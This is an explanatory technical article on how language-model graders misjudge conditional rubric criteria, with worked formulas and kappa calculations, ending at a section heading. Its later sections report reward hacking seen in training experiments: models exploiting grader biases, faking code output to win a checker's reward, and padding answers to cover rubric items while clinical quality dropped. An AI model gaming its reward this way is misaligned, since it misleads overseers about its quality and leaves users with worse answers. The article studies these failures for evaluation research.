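# Applicability errors and fulfillment errors when language models grade criteria

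## Grading a conditional criterion: does it apply, and was it met?

Language models now do much of the grading of other language models. A short program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but nobody knows how to write one that checks medical advice or a cover letter. So developers list in ordinary sentences what a good answer should do, and have a language model, called the grader or judge, compare each answer with this list, called a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a rubric formally as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each of which names something to assess, such as correctness, completeness or safety.

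*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge work, gives the grader one answer and one criterion per call, and the grader returns pass or fail. It makes fifteen separate calls per task, and the grader never sees the other criteria, so it cannot let a success on one make up for a failure on another. *CoCA* (2026), a method for training models on rubrics, puts the whole numbered list of criteria into a single call, and the grader marks each item as present or not present. Both then combine the verdicts into a score, typically the weight of the criteria that the answer met as a share of the total weight.

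The average of that number over many prompts is a benchmark score, which people use to compare models. The number can also be used to train a model, in which case it is called a rubric reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled sixteen answers to each prompt from the model in training, had a grader assess them against the rubric for that prompt, and passed the resulting numbers to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. A mistaken verdict can therefore change how the trained model behaves. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the grader reads the whole rubric and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10, but nobody can tell from that rating which criterion the grader misjudged.

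### The condition and the requirement

Many criteria are conditional, meaning they apply only in some cases. An example is "If the user says they take a medicine, the reply warns about interactions." The condition is that the user says they take a medicine, and the requirement is that the reply warns about interactions. A conditional criterion's applicability is whether its condition holds in a particular case, and its fulfillment is whether the reply meets the requirement when the condition holds.

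Three short conversations give the three possible correct verdicts.

- **Met.** A woman writes that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The reply warns her that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding and suggests that she speak to a pharmacist first.
- **Unmet.** The same woman asks the same question. The reply gives the usual dose of ibuprofen, recommends taking it with food, and leaves the warfarin out altogether.
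- **Not applicable.** A man asks which stretches help a sore knee after running. He mentions no medicine, and the reply describes two stretches.

The verdict in the third conversation would be the same if the reply had mentioned drug interactions. Mentioning them might be useful or might be clutter, but this criterion doesn't apply because the user never said he takes anything.

In real cases, it can be hard to tell whether the condition applies or whether the reply meets the requirement. Suppose the user writes that she stopped taking warfarin last month, that her mother takes it, or that she has a vitamin D tablet every morning. A grader can misjudge whether she has said that she takes a medicine, even if it reads the reply correctly. If she does say that she takes warfarin, and the reply tells her to "check with your doctor before starting anything new", the condition applies, but it is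 unclear whether such a vague sentence counts as a warning about interactions. Rubric designers have rules for doubts about fulfillment. The judge in *KWBench* passes an answer that covers the substance of a criterion without the expected vocabulary, while under the template in *CoCA*, an item with several parts fails if the answer misses any of them. Neither rule helps a grader decide whether taking vitamin D counts as taking a medicine.

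How often a grader has to decide whether a criterion applies depends on whether the rubric was written for one prompt or for reuse across many. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Someone writing a rubric for the runner's question can see that he mentions no medicine and leave out the medicine criterion. The writer of a reusable rubric can't do this, because the prompt isn't known yet. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) study reusable rubrics in *PReMISE*. They check, among other design properties, whether a criterion has a clearly bounded scope, and one repair they allow is an "applicability gate", wording that limits when the criterion applies. Yet the judge in their formal set-up returns a number from 0 to 10 on every criterion, even when the case falls outside the gate.

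### What settles the condition

A grader can tell whether the medicine criterion applies by reading the user's message. For a criterion such as "if the assistant works for a pharmacy, the reply offers to put the user in touch with a pharmacist", applicability depends on the operator's instructions, which are the system prompt a company uses to set up its assistant. For a criterion such as "if the reply recommends a drug, it gives the maximum daily dose", applicability depends on the reply itself and can't be decided until the reply exists.

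*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on the system prompts of 50 real agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks, often with tools). It describes conditions that depend on the input and conditions that depend on the model's own output. As an example of the second kind, it gives formatting rules for Markdown, a simple markup language, that apply only if the reply uses Markdown. The evaluation checks the condition first and leaves the rule out of the scoring if the condition is false.

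A condition about the user's message or the system prompt holds either for every answer to that prompt or for none, so a person can settle it once and store the result. A condition about the answer has to be checked for each answer. The model under test also partly controls whether such a condition holds, since a reply that recommends no drug never triggers the rule about doses.

### Nine combinations of correct verdict and grader's verdict

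The correct verdict and the grader's verdict can each be one of three options, which gives nine combinations. The grader is right in three of them, and the other six are errors of different kinds.

| Correct verdict | Grader marks it met | Grader marks it unmet | Grader marks it not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Met** | Correct | Wrong fail | Wrong exclusion of a met criterion |
| **Unmet** | Wrong pass | Correct | Wrong exclusion of an unmet criterion |
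| **Not applicable** | Wrong application, marked met | Wrong application, marked unmet | Correct |

A wrong fail and a wrong pass are both fulfillment errors. The grader correctly treats the criterion as applicable but misjudges whether the reply meets it. It either misses the bleeding warning that the reply gave the woman (a wrong fail) or credits the reply with a warning it doesn't contain (a wrong pass).

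The remaining four cells are applicability errors. A wrong exclusion happens when the woman says she takes warfarin but the grader marks the criterion not applicable, perhaps because she mentioned the drug only in passing. The grader then discards a success if the reply to her contained the warning, or a failure if it did not. A wrong application happens when the grader scores the runner's conversation as though he took a medicine. It may mark the criterion unmet because the reply about stretches has no warning, or met because the reply includes a general remark about painkillers.

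Using the table requires knowing the correct verdict. In practice, this is a reference label, usually from human annotators, who can misread a condition as easily as a model can. Comparing a grader's verdicts with reference labels is a meta-evaluation, which tests the grader rather than the model whose answers the grader reads.

Some graders cannot commit all six errors, because they lack the third column. The templates in *CoCA* and in *RuACT* (2026), another method for training on rubrics, allow only PRESENT and NOT_PRESENT. Such a grader never makes a wrong exclusion, but it also has no correct verdict available for the runner's conversation and could plausibly give either one. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a grader that reads the criterion this way will mark it as present. A grader that just searches the reply for a warning will find none and mark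 the criterion as not present. In a similar case, *CoCA* counts the criterion "Avoids mentioning strawberries" as present for the answer "Apples are red". Designers could adopt the same convention for false conditions, which would at least be consistent. But "met" would then mean "not violated", and a count of met criteria would no longer show how often the model gave a warning to someone who needed one.

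### "Not applicable" is different from "cannot assess"

A grader may also lack the evidence for a verdict. If the woman attaches a photograph of her prescription list and the grader receives only the text, the grader can't tell whether she said that she takes a medicine. In another case, the condition may plainly hold, but the reply breaks off in the middle of its second sentence. The right response in both cases is "cannot assess", which means that the record is incomplete. "Not applicable" is instead a finding that the condition is false. A fuller record of the runner's conversation would only confirm that finding, whereas the missing photograph or the rest of the reply could change "cannot assess" to any of the other three verdicts.

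The distinction between applicability and fulfillment also applies to matching patients to clinical trials, where the criteria describe patients rather than answers. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels: the stated condition holds for the patient, it does not hold, the information is missing or unresolved, or the criterion does not apply to this patient or situation. If a record documents a symptom but not its duration, a criterion about duration is unresolved. A criterion about pregnancy does not apply to a man, even if his record is incomplete.

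Confusing missing evidence with an ordinary failure is also harmful. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), which concerns Polish procurement appeals, added the label "undecidable" to distinguish the two. An unfounded allegation leads to dismissal, whereas one with too few supporting facts would normally lead to a request for more facts.

Many grading systems nevertheless use one label for both purposes. In *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), the grader can mark yes-or-no criteria as MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS. The instructions reserve CANNOT_ASSESS for problems such as missing attachments or garbled text, and there is no separate verdict for a false condition. Multiple-choice criteria have an option headed "NA / NOT APPLICABLE", but despite its name, it is also meant for missing or unreadable evidence, so it doesn't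 fit the runner's conversation. Its instruction reads "Select NA only when the question genuinely cannot be answered", and the examples are again missing attachments and garbled text.

The same authors also built a dataset of chatbot conversations, CHARM-100, and there N/A has its ordinary meaning. On the criterion of specificity, the label goes to questions that do not call for concrete recommendations, for instance a request for a definition. A grader that followed the framework's printed instruction to the letter would withhold N/A from exactly those conversations, since it can read all of them without difficulty. (The printed instruction comes from a later release of the software than the one behind the published CHARM-100 results, so the clash is one of definitions and does not by itself account for any score.)

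Final labels can also merge cases that the grader recorded separately. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests characters in a life-simulation game against criteria such as how a character responds to an insult from a family member. The grader fills in one field, "covered", for whether the triggering situation occurred, and another, "satisfied", for whether the character behaved as required. It may enter false under "satisfied" only if "covered" is true. It also has separate statuses for a situation that never arose and for insufficient evidence. This design nearly separates the criterion's condition from its requirement. But the final labels are only pass, fail and insufficient, so a reader who sees "insufficient" cannot tell whether nobody insulted the character or whether somebody did and the response was too unclear to judge.

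Systems score merged labels differently. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for citations in Chinese legal research reports, uses "NA" for both insufficient input and deliberately skipped checks, and gives full marks for the check in both cases. *RuACT*, by contrast, counts every criterion as not present if the system can extract no usable answer. Autorubric drops the criterion from the calculation by default.

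Adding labels does not always prevent confusion between them. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TrialGPT, a system with separate labels for "not applicable" and "not enough information". Its developers reviewed its errors and still found cases where it had confused the two, which they attributed to unclear or overlapping definitions. A rubric has to state that "not applicable" means the condition is false and "not enough information" means evidence is missing, preferably with an example of each.

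### Cohen's kappa

To find out how well two graders agree, or how well one grader matches the reference labels, the obvious measure is the share of cases on which the two give the same label. That share can flatter them. If nearly every criterion in a dataset applies, two graders who mark "applies" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

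κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. To calculate pₑ, we multiply the fractions of cases to which the two raters give each label, then add the products across labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected if the raters labeled independently at those same rates, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

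An invented example shows how much correcting for chance agreement can matter. Two graders label 100 criteria as applicable or not applicable, and they agree on 90. If each marks 50 as applicable, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. If each marks 90 as applicable, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Raw agreement is 90% in both cases, and only the base rate (how often each label occurs) differs. Kappas from datasets with different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

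Weighted kappa is meant for ordered scales and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Met, unmet and not applicable have no natural order, so unweighted kappa is the right form for them. But a single kappa over all three labels treats a wrong exclusion and a wrong fail as the same amount of disagreement. Distinguishing these two errors requires one kappa for applicability over all cases and another for fulfillment over the cases both raters consider applicable.

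## How each kind of error changes scores and training

Many scoring systems leave out the criteria that don't apply to a reply and report the share of the rest that the reply meets. If A criteria of equal weight apply and the reply meets M of them, the score is

s = M / A

A fulfillment error changes only M. An applicability error changes A and sometimes M too, so its effect depends on how well the reply does on the other criteria.

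### The effect of a single error

Take the reply that describes two stretches to the runner with the sore knee. The grader uses a reusable rubric for health questions with five criteria:

1. The reply answers the question.
2. The reply uses plain language.
3. If the reply recommends an exercise, it explains how to do it.
4. If the user reports pain, the reply says when to see a doctor.
5. If the user says they take a medicine, the reply warns about interactions.

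The reply meets the first three criteria and misses the fourth. The fifth doesn't apply. So A is 4, M is 3, and the correct score is 0.75. The table shows how a single mistake by the grader changes the score.

| Error | What the grader does | Score | Change in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong exclusion of an unmet criterion | Decides that a sore knee isn't pain and drops criterion 4 | 3/3 = 1.00 | + s/(A − 1) |
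| Wrong exclusion of a met criterion | Decides that a stretch isn't an exercise and drops criterion 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 | − (1 − s)/(A − 1) |
| Wrong application, marked unmet | Looks for a warning about interactions and finds none | 3/5 = 0.60 | − s/(A + 1) |
| Wrong application, marked met | Takes a passing remark about painkillers for the warning | 4/5 = 0.80 | + (1 − s)/(A + 1) |
| Wrong pass | Takes "listen to your body" for advice on when to see a doctor | 4/4 = 1.00 | + 1/A |
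| Wrong fail | Overlooks the explanation of the stretches | 2/4 = 0.50 | − 1/A |

To get the formulas in the last column, subtract the correct score from the mistaken one. If the grader drops an unmet criterion, M stays the same and A falls by one:

M/(A − 1) − M/A = M/(A(A − 1)) = s/(A − 1)

If the grader drops a met criterion, M falls by one as well:

(M − 1)/(A − 1) − M/A = −(A − M)/(A(A − 1)) = −(1 − s)/(A − 1)

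Wrongly applying a criterion raises A by one. If the grader marks the extra criterion unmet, the score changes by M/(A + 1) − M/A = −s/(A + 1). If the grader marks it met, the score changes by (M + 1)/(A + 1) − M/A = (1 − s)/(A + 1). The pattern is the same with unequal weights. If the applicable criteria have total weight W, dropping an unmet criterion of weight w adds s × w/(W − w) to the score, and the other formulas change in the same way.

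Two of the mistakes in the table produce a perfect score of 1.00, and both concern criterion 4, which checks whether the reply says when to see a doctor. In one case the grader skips the criterion, and in the other it wrongly marks the criterion as met. The score alone doesn't show which mistake occurred, but the first calls for a clearer definition of pain and the second for a stricter definition of the advice. Both mistakes give the same score whenever that criterion is the only one the reply misses. If the reply misses several, wrongly passing one raises the score more than skipping it. For example, if a reply meets one criterion out of four, skipping an unmet criterion raises the score from 1/4 to 1/3, while passing it raises the score to 2/4.

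Errors can also cancel. A grader that drops criterion 3 and wrongly marks criterion 5 as met still gives the correct score of 3/4. Comparing only total scores with human scores would not reveal either error.

An exclusion changes the score more when fewer criteria apply. If a reply meets half of its criteria, dropping an unmet one adds about 0.03 to the score when twenty criteria apply and 0.50 when two apply. If only one applies and the grader drops it, M/A is undefined and the software needs a special rule. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework gives a score of 0 when no criteria remain, so excluding the only applicable criterion can change a score from 1 to 0. Their formula also treats rubrics that contain only penalties separately, starting the score at 1 and lowering it for each penalty incurred. Suppose a rubric has one ordinary criterion, which the reply misses, and one penalty, which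 the reply avoids. Dropping the ordinary criterion then raises the score from 0 to 1.

Excluding an item can also have a larger effect when a score is an average of averages. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports that AI agents write, has a grader rate each item from 1 to 10 or mark it N/A, and leaves N/A items out of every average. It averages the coverage items and the quality items separately, then takes the mean of the two averages, or uses just one if the other doesn't exist. If a criterion has one coverage item, rated 2, and a quality average of 8, its score is 5. If the grader marks the coverage item N/A instead, the score rises to 8, no matter how many quality items there are.

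### Whether the errors average out

A benchmark averages over many replies, so single errors matter less than the direction in which they tend to go. Suppose a grader wrongly excludes one applicable criterion, with no connection to whether the reply meets it. The excluded criterion is unmet with probability 1 − s and met with probability s, so the expected change is

(1 − s) × s/(A − 1) − s × (1 − s)/(A − 1) = 0

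Individual scores become noisier, but their average does not change. If the excluded criterion is instead unmet with a different probability u, the expected change is (u − (1 − s))/(A − 1). The average therefore rises if unmet criteria make up a larger share of the criteria the grader excludes than of the applicable criteria.

This is plausible because the grader usually decides whether a criterion applies with the reply in front of it. The medicine criterion looks relevant if the reply to the woman on warfarin discusses her medicine, but if the reply never mentions warfarin, a careless grader may conclude that medicines have no bearing on the conversation and drop the criterion because of an omission that should count as a failure. Suppose a grader drops a fifth of all unmet criteria and no met ones. A model that meets 75 of 100 applicable criteria then scores 75/95, or 0.79, instead of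 0.75. A model that meets 50 gains almost 6 points and one that meets 95 gains only 1, so the weaker model appears closer to the stronger one than it is. Compliance scores can be distorted in a similar way when they exclude prompts that a model declined to answer.

A benchmark can prevent this by taking applicability from reference labels. *TeleMedBench* (2026), which evaluates AI doctors in online consultations, calculates its pass rates for areas such as medication and referral only over cases where the reference labels mark the area as applicable. Leaving out a plan in an applicable area normally counts as unacceptable, though leaving out an elective outpatient referral may pass. A separate judge assesses recommendations in areas that don't apply, and its verdicts don't count toward these pass rates. The grader's applicability errors therefore can't affect the pass rates, but any errors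 in the reference labels still do.

Wrong applications don't average out so easily. Let q be the probability that the grader marks a wrongly applied criterion as met. The expected change in the score is

q × (1 − s)/(A + 1) − (1 − q) × s/(A + 1) = (q − s)/(A + 1)

Wrong applications therefore move the score toward q. For a criterion that requires something, q is usually low, since a reply about stretches is unlikely to contain a warning about drug interactions. With q at 0.05, the runner's expected score falls by 0.14. For a prohibition, q is usually high. Suppose the rubric includes "If the user is under 18, the reply does not recommend supplements", and the runner is 40. Few replies about stretches recommend supplements, so a grader that applies the rule by mistake will nearly always mark it met. With q at 0.95, the expected score rises by 0.04. A wrongly applied prohibition raises the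 expected score only if q is greater than s, so it can't help a reply that already meets every other criterion.

How the two effects balance depends on what the rubric contains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that forbid something or check whether claims are true carried only 8.6%. With that mix, wrongly applying a criterion should mostly lower scores. Omitting a rule's exceptions has a similar effect. In *BMMS* (2026), a study of whether models comply with written policies, some test items omitted an exemption in the original rule, so a model that correctly relied on the exemption counted as non-compliant.

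### If "not applicable" counts as a pass or a fail

Some systems give full credit for inapplicable criteria, as *LegalCiteTrust* does for skipped citation checks. All five criteria then stay in the denominator, and the correct score for the reply to the runner is 4/5, or 0.80.

Under this convention, a wrong exclusion can raise the score but never lower it. If the grader excludes the unmet criterion about seeing a doctor, that criterion counts as a pass and the score becomes 1.00. If it excludes the met criterion about exercises, that criterion still counts as a pass and the score stays at 0.80. Wrongly applying a criterion can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Marking the medicine criterion unmet gives 3/5, or 0.60, and marking it met changes nothing. Wrongly excluding an unmet criterion also gives the same score as wrongly passing it, whatever the other verdicts are.

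If inapplicable criteria earn nothing, the directions reverse. The correct score is 3/5, or 0.60. Excluding a met criterion lowers it to 0.40, wrongly marking the medicine criterion met raises it to 0.80, and the other two applicability errors have no effect. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework drops unassessable criteria by default, but it also has settings called ZERO, PARTIAL and FAIL. Changing the setting can therefore determine whether exclusions raise or lower benchmark scores, even when the grader's verdicts stay the same.

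Giving full credit for criteria that don't apply can also hide failures when most of a rubric is irrelevant to most prompts. Suppose only one of twenty criteria applies, and the reply misses it. The score is 0 if the system drops the other nineteen and 0.95 if it passes them. A model that never warns anyone about drug interactions could score highly on a benchmark where few users take medicines.

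### When training compares replies to the same prompt

Reinforcement learning uses the scores differently. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares the scores of several replies to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, give the formula that turns each reply's reward r into an "advantage":

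advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In practice, the denominator also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. Adding the same amount to every reward in the group does not change the advantages, because the mean shifts by that amount too. A grading error therefore affects training only if it changes how the replies' rewards compare with each other.

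When a condition concerns the user's message, it is the same for the whole group, so the grader may well make the same applicability error each time. For example, suppose two replies to the runner both meet three of the four applicable criteria, and one also warns about drug interactions, which he doesn't need. Both should score 3/4. If the grader wrongly applies the medicine criterion to both, the reply with the unneeded warning gets 4/5 and the other gets 3/5, so training favors the warning.

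The size of that difference hardly matters, because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of 16 equally good replies add the unneeded warning, correct verdicts give all 16 the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the group. If the grader wrongly applies the criterion, the four get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other twelve about −0.58. These figures would be the same if the rubric had fifty criteria and the warning counted for only a fiftieth of the reward. Over many such prompts, the model could learn to warn everyone, much as some models bring a user's stored preferences into tasks where they don't belong.

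If none of the replies contains the warning, the same error is harmless. Each score drops from M/A to M/(A + 1), which shrinks all the differences in the group by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation restores them. (The Dr. GRPO variant omits this division, so its learning signal would shrink by a fifth when four criteria apply.) Criteria that don't separate the replies are common. *RuACT* found in one medical training run that none of the sampled replies satisfied the criterion in 25.19% of prompt-criterion pairs, and that all of them did in another 35.69%. Its method tries to use both groups. When no reply satisfies a criterion, the method shows that criterion to a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, and trains the model toward the teacher's predictions. That makes sense if the criterion is hard. But replies to a runner may all lack a warning about interactions because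 he doesn't need one. If the rubric includes that criterion by mistake, the teacher would pass on the unneeded behavior even though no reply had shown it.

When the grader wrongly excludes a criterion from both replies, training loses the incentive to meet it. Suppose neither reply to the woman on warfarin recommends an exercise, so criteria 1, 2, 4 and 5 apply. Both replies answer her question in plain language, neither says when to see a doctor, and only one warns about bleeding. The reply with the warning should get 3/4 and the other 2/4. If the grader excludes the medicine criterion from both, each gets 2/3, and training no longer favors the warning.

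Excluding the medicine criterion may even discourage the warning, because warnings make replies longer. If the rubric also has a brevity criterion that only the reply without the warning meets, each reply gets 3/5 with correct verdicts. Once the grader excludes the medicine criterion, the reply with the warning gets 2/4 and the one without it gets 3/4.

The grader may also exclude the criterion only for the reply that ignores the warfarin, the same pattern that inflates benchmark scores. Without the brevity criterion, the reply with the warning gets 3/4 and the reply that ignores the warfarin gets 2/3, so the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.08. A third reply might tell the woman to "check with your doctor before starting anything new". If the grader applies the criterion to this reply and finds the warning too vague, it gets 2/4 and scores below the reply that ignores the warfarin.

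Conditions about the reply create incentives even when the grader makes no mistakes, because the model can avoid triggering them. Avoiding exercises earns full credit on criterion 3 if inapplicable criteria count as passes, and none if they count as fails. If the score excludes inapplicable criteria, recommending an exercise changes the expected score by (q − s)/(A + 1), where q is now the chance that the reply will explain the exercise well enough. A model can then raise its score by avoiding whatever it does less well than the rest. When a condition is about the user's message, all three conventions rank the replies in a group the same way as long as the verdicts are correct.

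### Experiments with wrong verdicts in training

None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here injects applicability errors separately from fulfillment errors. Gupta and Joshi classify errors by origin, by direction (false positives are wrong passes, false negatives are wrong fails) and by structure (random or systematic), but they have no separate category for applicability. So most of the evidence applies directly to fulfillment errors and only by analogy to applicability errors.

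The theory of random errors is fairly simple. Suppose a grader wrongly passes bad answers at a rate p and wrongly fails good ones at a rate n. The expected reward is then p for a bad answer and 1 − n for a good one. Only the difference between them matters in a comparison, and Gupta and Joshi call this difference J:

J = 1 − p − n

The theory predicts that the model learns more slowly as J falls, learns nothing when J is 0 and learns the wrong thing when J is negative. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this on programming tasks and found that the direction of the errors also mattered. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi compiled, models at a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. However, J can't describe the error of applying a criterion that doesn't apply, because J measures how much of the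 correct incentive remains, and in that case the correct incentive is zero.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) comes closest to testing an error that every reply to a prompt shares. The researchers trained models on 374 short programming problems, each with three unit tests (small programs that check the answer). They treat a set of unit tests as analogous to a rubric. They flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns. In one, a test chosen at random gave the wrong result for the whole group of answers to a problem. In another, each result had an independent chance of being wrong. With the model Qwen3 8B, the final score on separate problems was 0.884 without errors, 0.881 with the shared errors and 0.852 with the independent ones.

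Shared errors thus did less damage at the same error rate, but most of these runs used only one or two random seeds. The analogy with applicability errors is also loose, because a flipped test rewards failing it, whereas a wrong exclusion removes the test and a wrong application adds one that shouldn't be there. The researchers also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so an error in one round could offset an error in another, but a grader that counts vitamin D as a medicine will probably do so every time. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) similarly distinguishes independent errors on separate criteria, which partly average out within a rubric, from systematic or correlated errors, which do not.

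Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but their design can't show which kind of error is worse. They flipped all the good results in a group together, all the bad ones, or both. If only one of these flips happens, every answer gets the same reward, so training can't favor the good answers over the bad ones. If both happen, the bad answers get the higher reward. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome.

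Systematic errors can be far more harmful. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors and a rule that rejected correct answers in a common format mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6% when the accepted word was "python". The models had learned to write something that looked like a Python program and to make up its output.

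Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model can have the rewarded habit and still answer well. A model can say "Certainly" and still add correctly, but pretending to run code replaces the calculation. Wrongly applying the medicine criterion would also reward a recognizable kind of text, the unneeded warning. This seems closer to "Certainly", since a reply can include the warning and still describe the stretches well. The damage should also be smaller than in the experiment, where the rewarded word earned the whole reward, because in a rubric the warning earns only one criterion's share and the other criteria still separate good replies from bad ones.

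The same experiments included errors roughly like wrong exclusions. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. But the researchers note that if a checker rejects everything from a whole domain, the model gets no useful signal there and can't learn to avoid the error. A grader that always excludes the medicine criterion when the user mentions the drug only in passing would likewise give the model no useful signal, but only for that criterion on those prompts.

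With real graders, wrong passes can become more common as training goes on. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics with either a weak or a strong grader and checked the grader's verdicts against those of three leading models. At the start, wrong passes made up 10.3% of the weak grader's verdicts on medical criteria and wrong fails 6.8%. For the strong grader, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to pass and measured the share that all three leading models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate after the model has adapted to the grader.

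Models don't find every weakness in a grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that builds chosen biases into a rubric grader. Gupta and Joshi report that models exploited six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

Experiments that damage the rubric give some indirect evidence about exclusions. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), one set of rubrics reversed the sign of every criterion, so that good behavior lost points. Gupta and Joshi report that this reduced the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas incomplete rubrics did only mild damage. A criterion missing from the rubric has the same effect on training as one that the grader always excludes, so the result suggests that exclusions are less harmful than reversed verdicts. However,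 the result is an average and would hide a large loss on one important warning.

A model can learn to add unneeded material even from a grader that makes no applicability errors. Before any training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric reward changed. Naming an additional item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless test changed the reward by 0.3 points and deleting the key advice changed it by −0.9, no more than the roughly one point that paraphrasing alone produced. After training on this reward, Qwen3-4B covered more of the rubric, and its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Because the rubric does not penalize superfluous advice, its other criteria would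 not offset a wrongly applied criterion that rewards such advice.

That study's remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the reply meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Under this reward, the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points, and the trained model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, above 26.0 but still well below the untrained model. However, grouping would make some applicability errors lower the score more. If the medicine criterion is grouped with three criteria that the reply to the runner meets, wrongly applying it and marking it unmet removes the credit for all three.

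*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) examined how a wrong pass changes training and also used prompts in which applicability varies. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 replies that had earned credit for a criterion, had a language model delete everything that satisfied the criterion, and graded the replies again. Two graders still credited 82.0% and 69.8% of the criteria they had credited in the intact replies. Removing a single undeserved credit could turn a reply's advantage from positive to negative, so training with that credit would reinforce a reply it should discourage.

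Their training method pairs each prompt with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age. A label records whether each criterion stays the same across the pair or changes in its content, weight or applicability. The grader scores each reply only against the rubric for its own version of the prompt, so giving everyone the same warning should score lower than giving warnings that depend on the facts. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the full method improved accuracy by 6.00 to 20.40 percentage points over ordinary training with a fixed rubric. The method also adjusts the weights and rewrites criteria during training, and it changes how the grader gives credit, so the gain can't be attributed to the paired prompts alone.

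## Tests against reference labels, with and without a not-applicable option

Comparing a grader's verdicts with reference labels reveals applicability errors only if the labels include "not applicable". If annotators must call every criterion met or unmet, a disagreement about whether a criterion applies appears as a wrong pass or a wrong fail.

### The not-applicable option in CHARM-100

CHARM-100, the dataset that Rao and Callison-Burch published with their grading framework, offers a not-applicable option on one of its six criteria, specificity. The option is for questions that don't call for concrete recommendations, and the four other levels range from very vague to very specific. The other criteria are factual accuracy, satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and length. A language model wrote the 100 conversations, each with one user message and one reply, and also assigned the reference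 labels.

The grader was Gemini-3-Flash. It chose N/A 16 times, although only nine cases have that reference label.

| Reference label for specificity | Grader chose N/A | Grader chose a level |
|---|---|---|
| N/A | 6 | 3 (wrong applications) |
| A level | 10 (wrong exclusions) | 81 |

The grader and the reference labels agree on whether the criterion applies in 87 of 100 cases, fewer than the 91 in which a grader that never chose N/A would have agreed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.412.

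On factual accuracy, where every reply is either accurate or not, the same grader also agreed with the reference labels in 87 cases, but there kappa is 0.642. It would be easy to conclude that the grader is much worse at judging applicability than at checking facts. The two calculations show where the difference comes from. The reference labels contain 9 N/A cases and the grader chose N/A 16 times, so

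pₑ = 0.09 × 0.16 + 0.91 × 0.84 = 0.779

κ = (0.870 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) = 0.41

For factual accuracy, the reference labels call 72 replies accurate, and the grader called 81 accurate:

pₑ = 0.72 × 0.81 + 0.28 × 0.19 = 0.636

κ = (0.870 − 0.636) / (1 − 0.636) = 0.64

Observed agreement is 0.870 in both cases, so the difference between the kappas comes entirely from expected chance agreement (pₑ), which is higher for applicability because N/A is rare.

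This doesn't prove that the grader is equally good at both tasks. It missed a third of the N/A cases and wrongly excluded 11% of the others. If it kept those error rates on a dataset with 28 N/A cases, as many as CHARM-100 has inaccurate replies, agreement would fall to about 83%, but kappa would rise to about 0.57. The change in base rate alone would close two-thirds of the gap in kappa. The rest reflects a real difference in the errors, mainly that the grader called only 2 of the 72 accurate replies inaccurate.

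### Specificity when both sides say it applies

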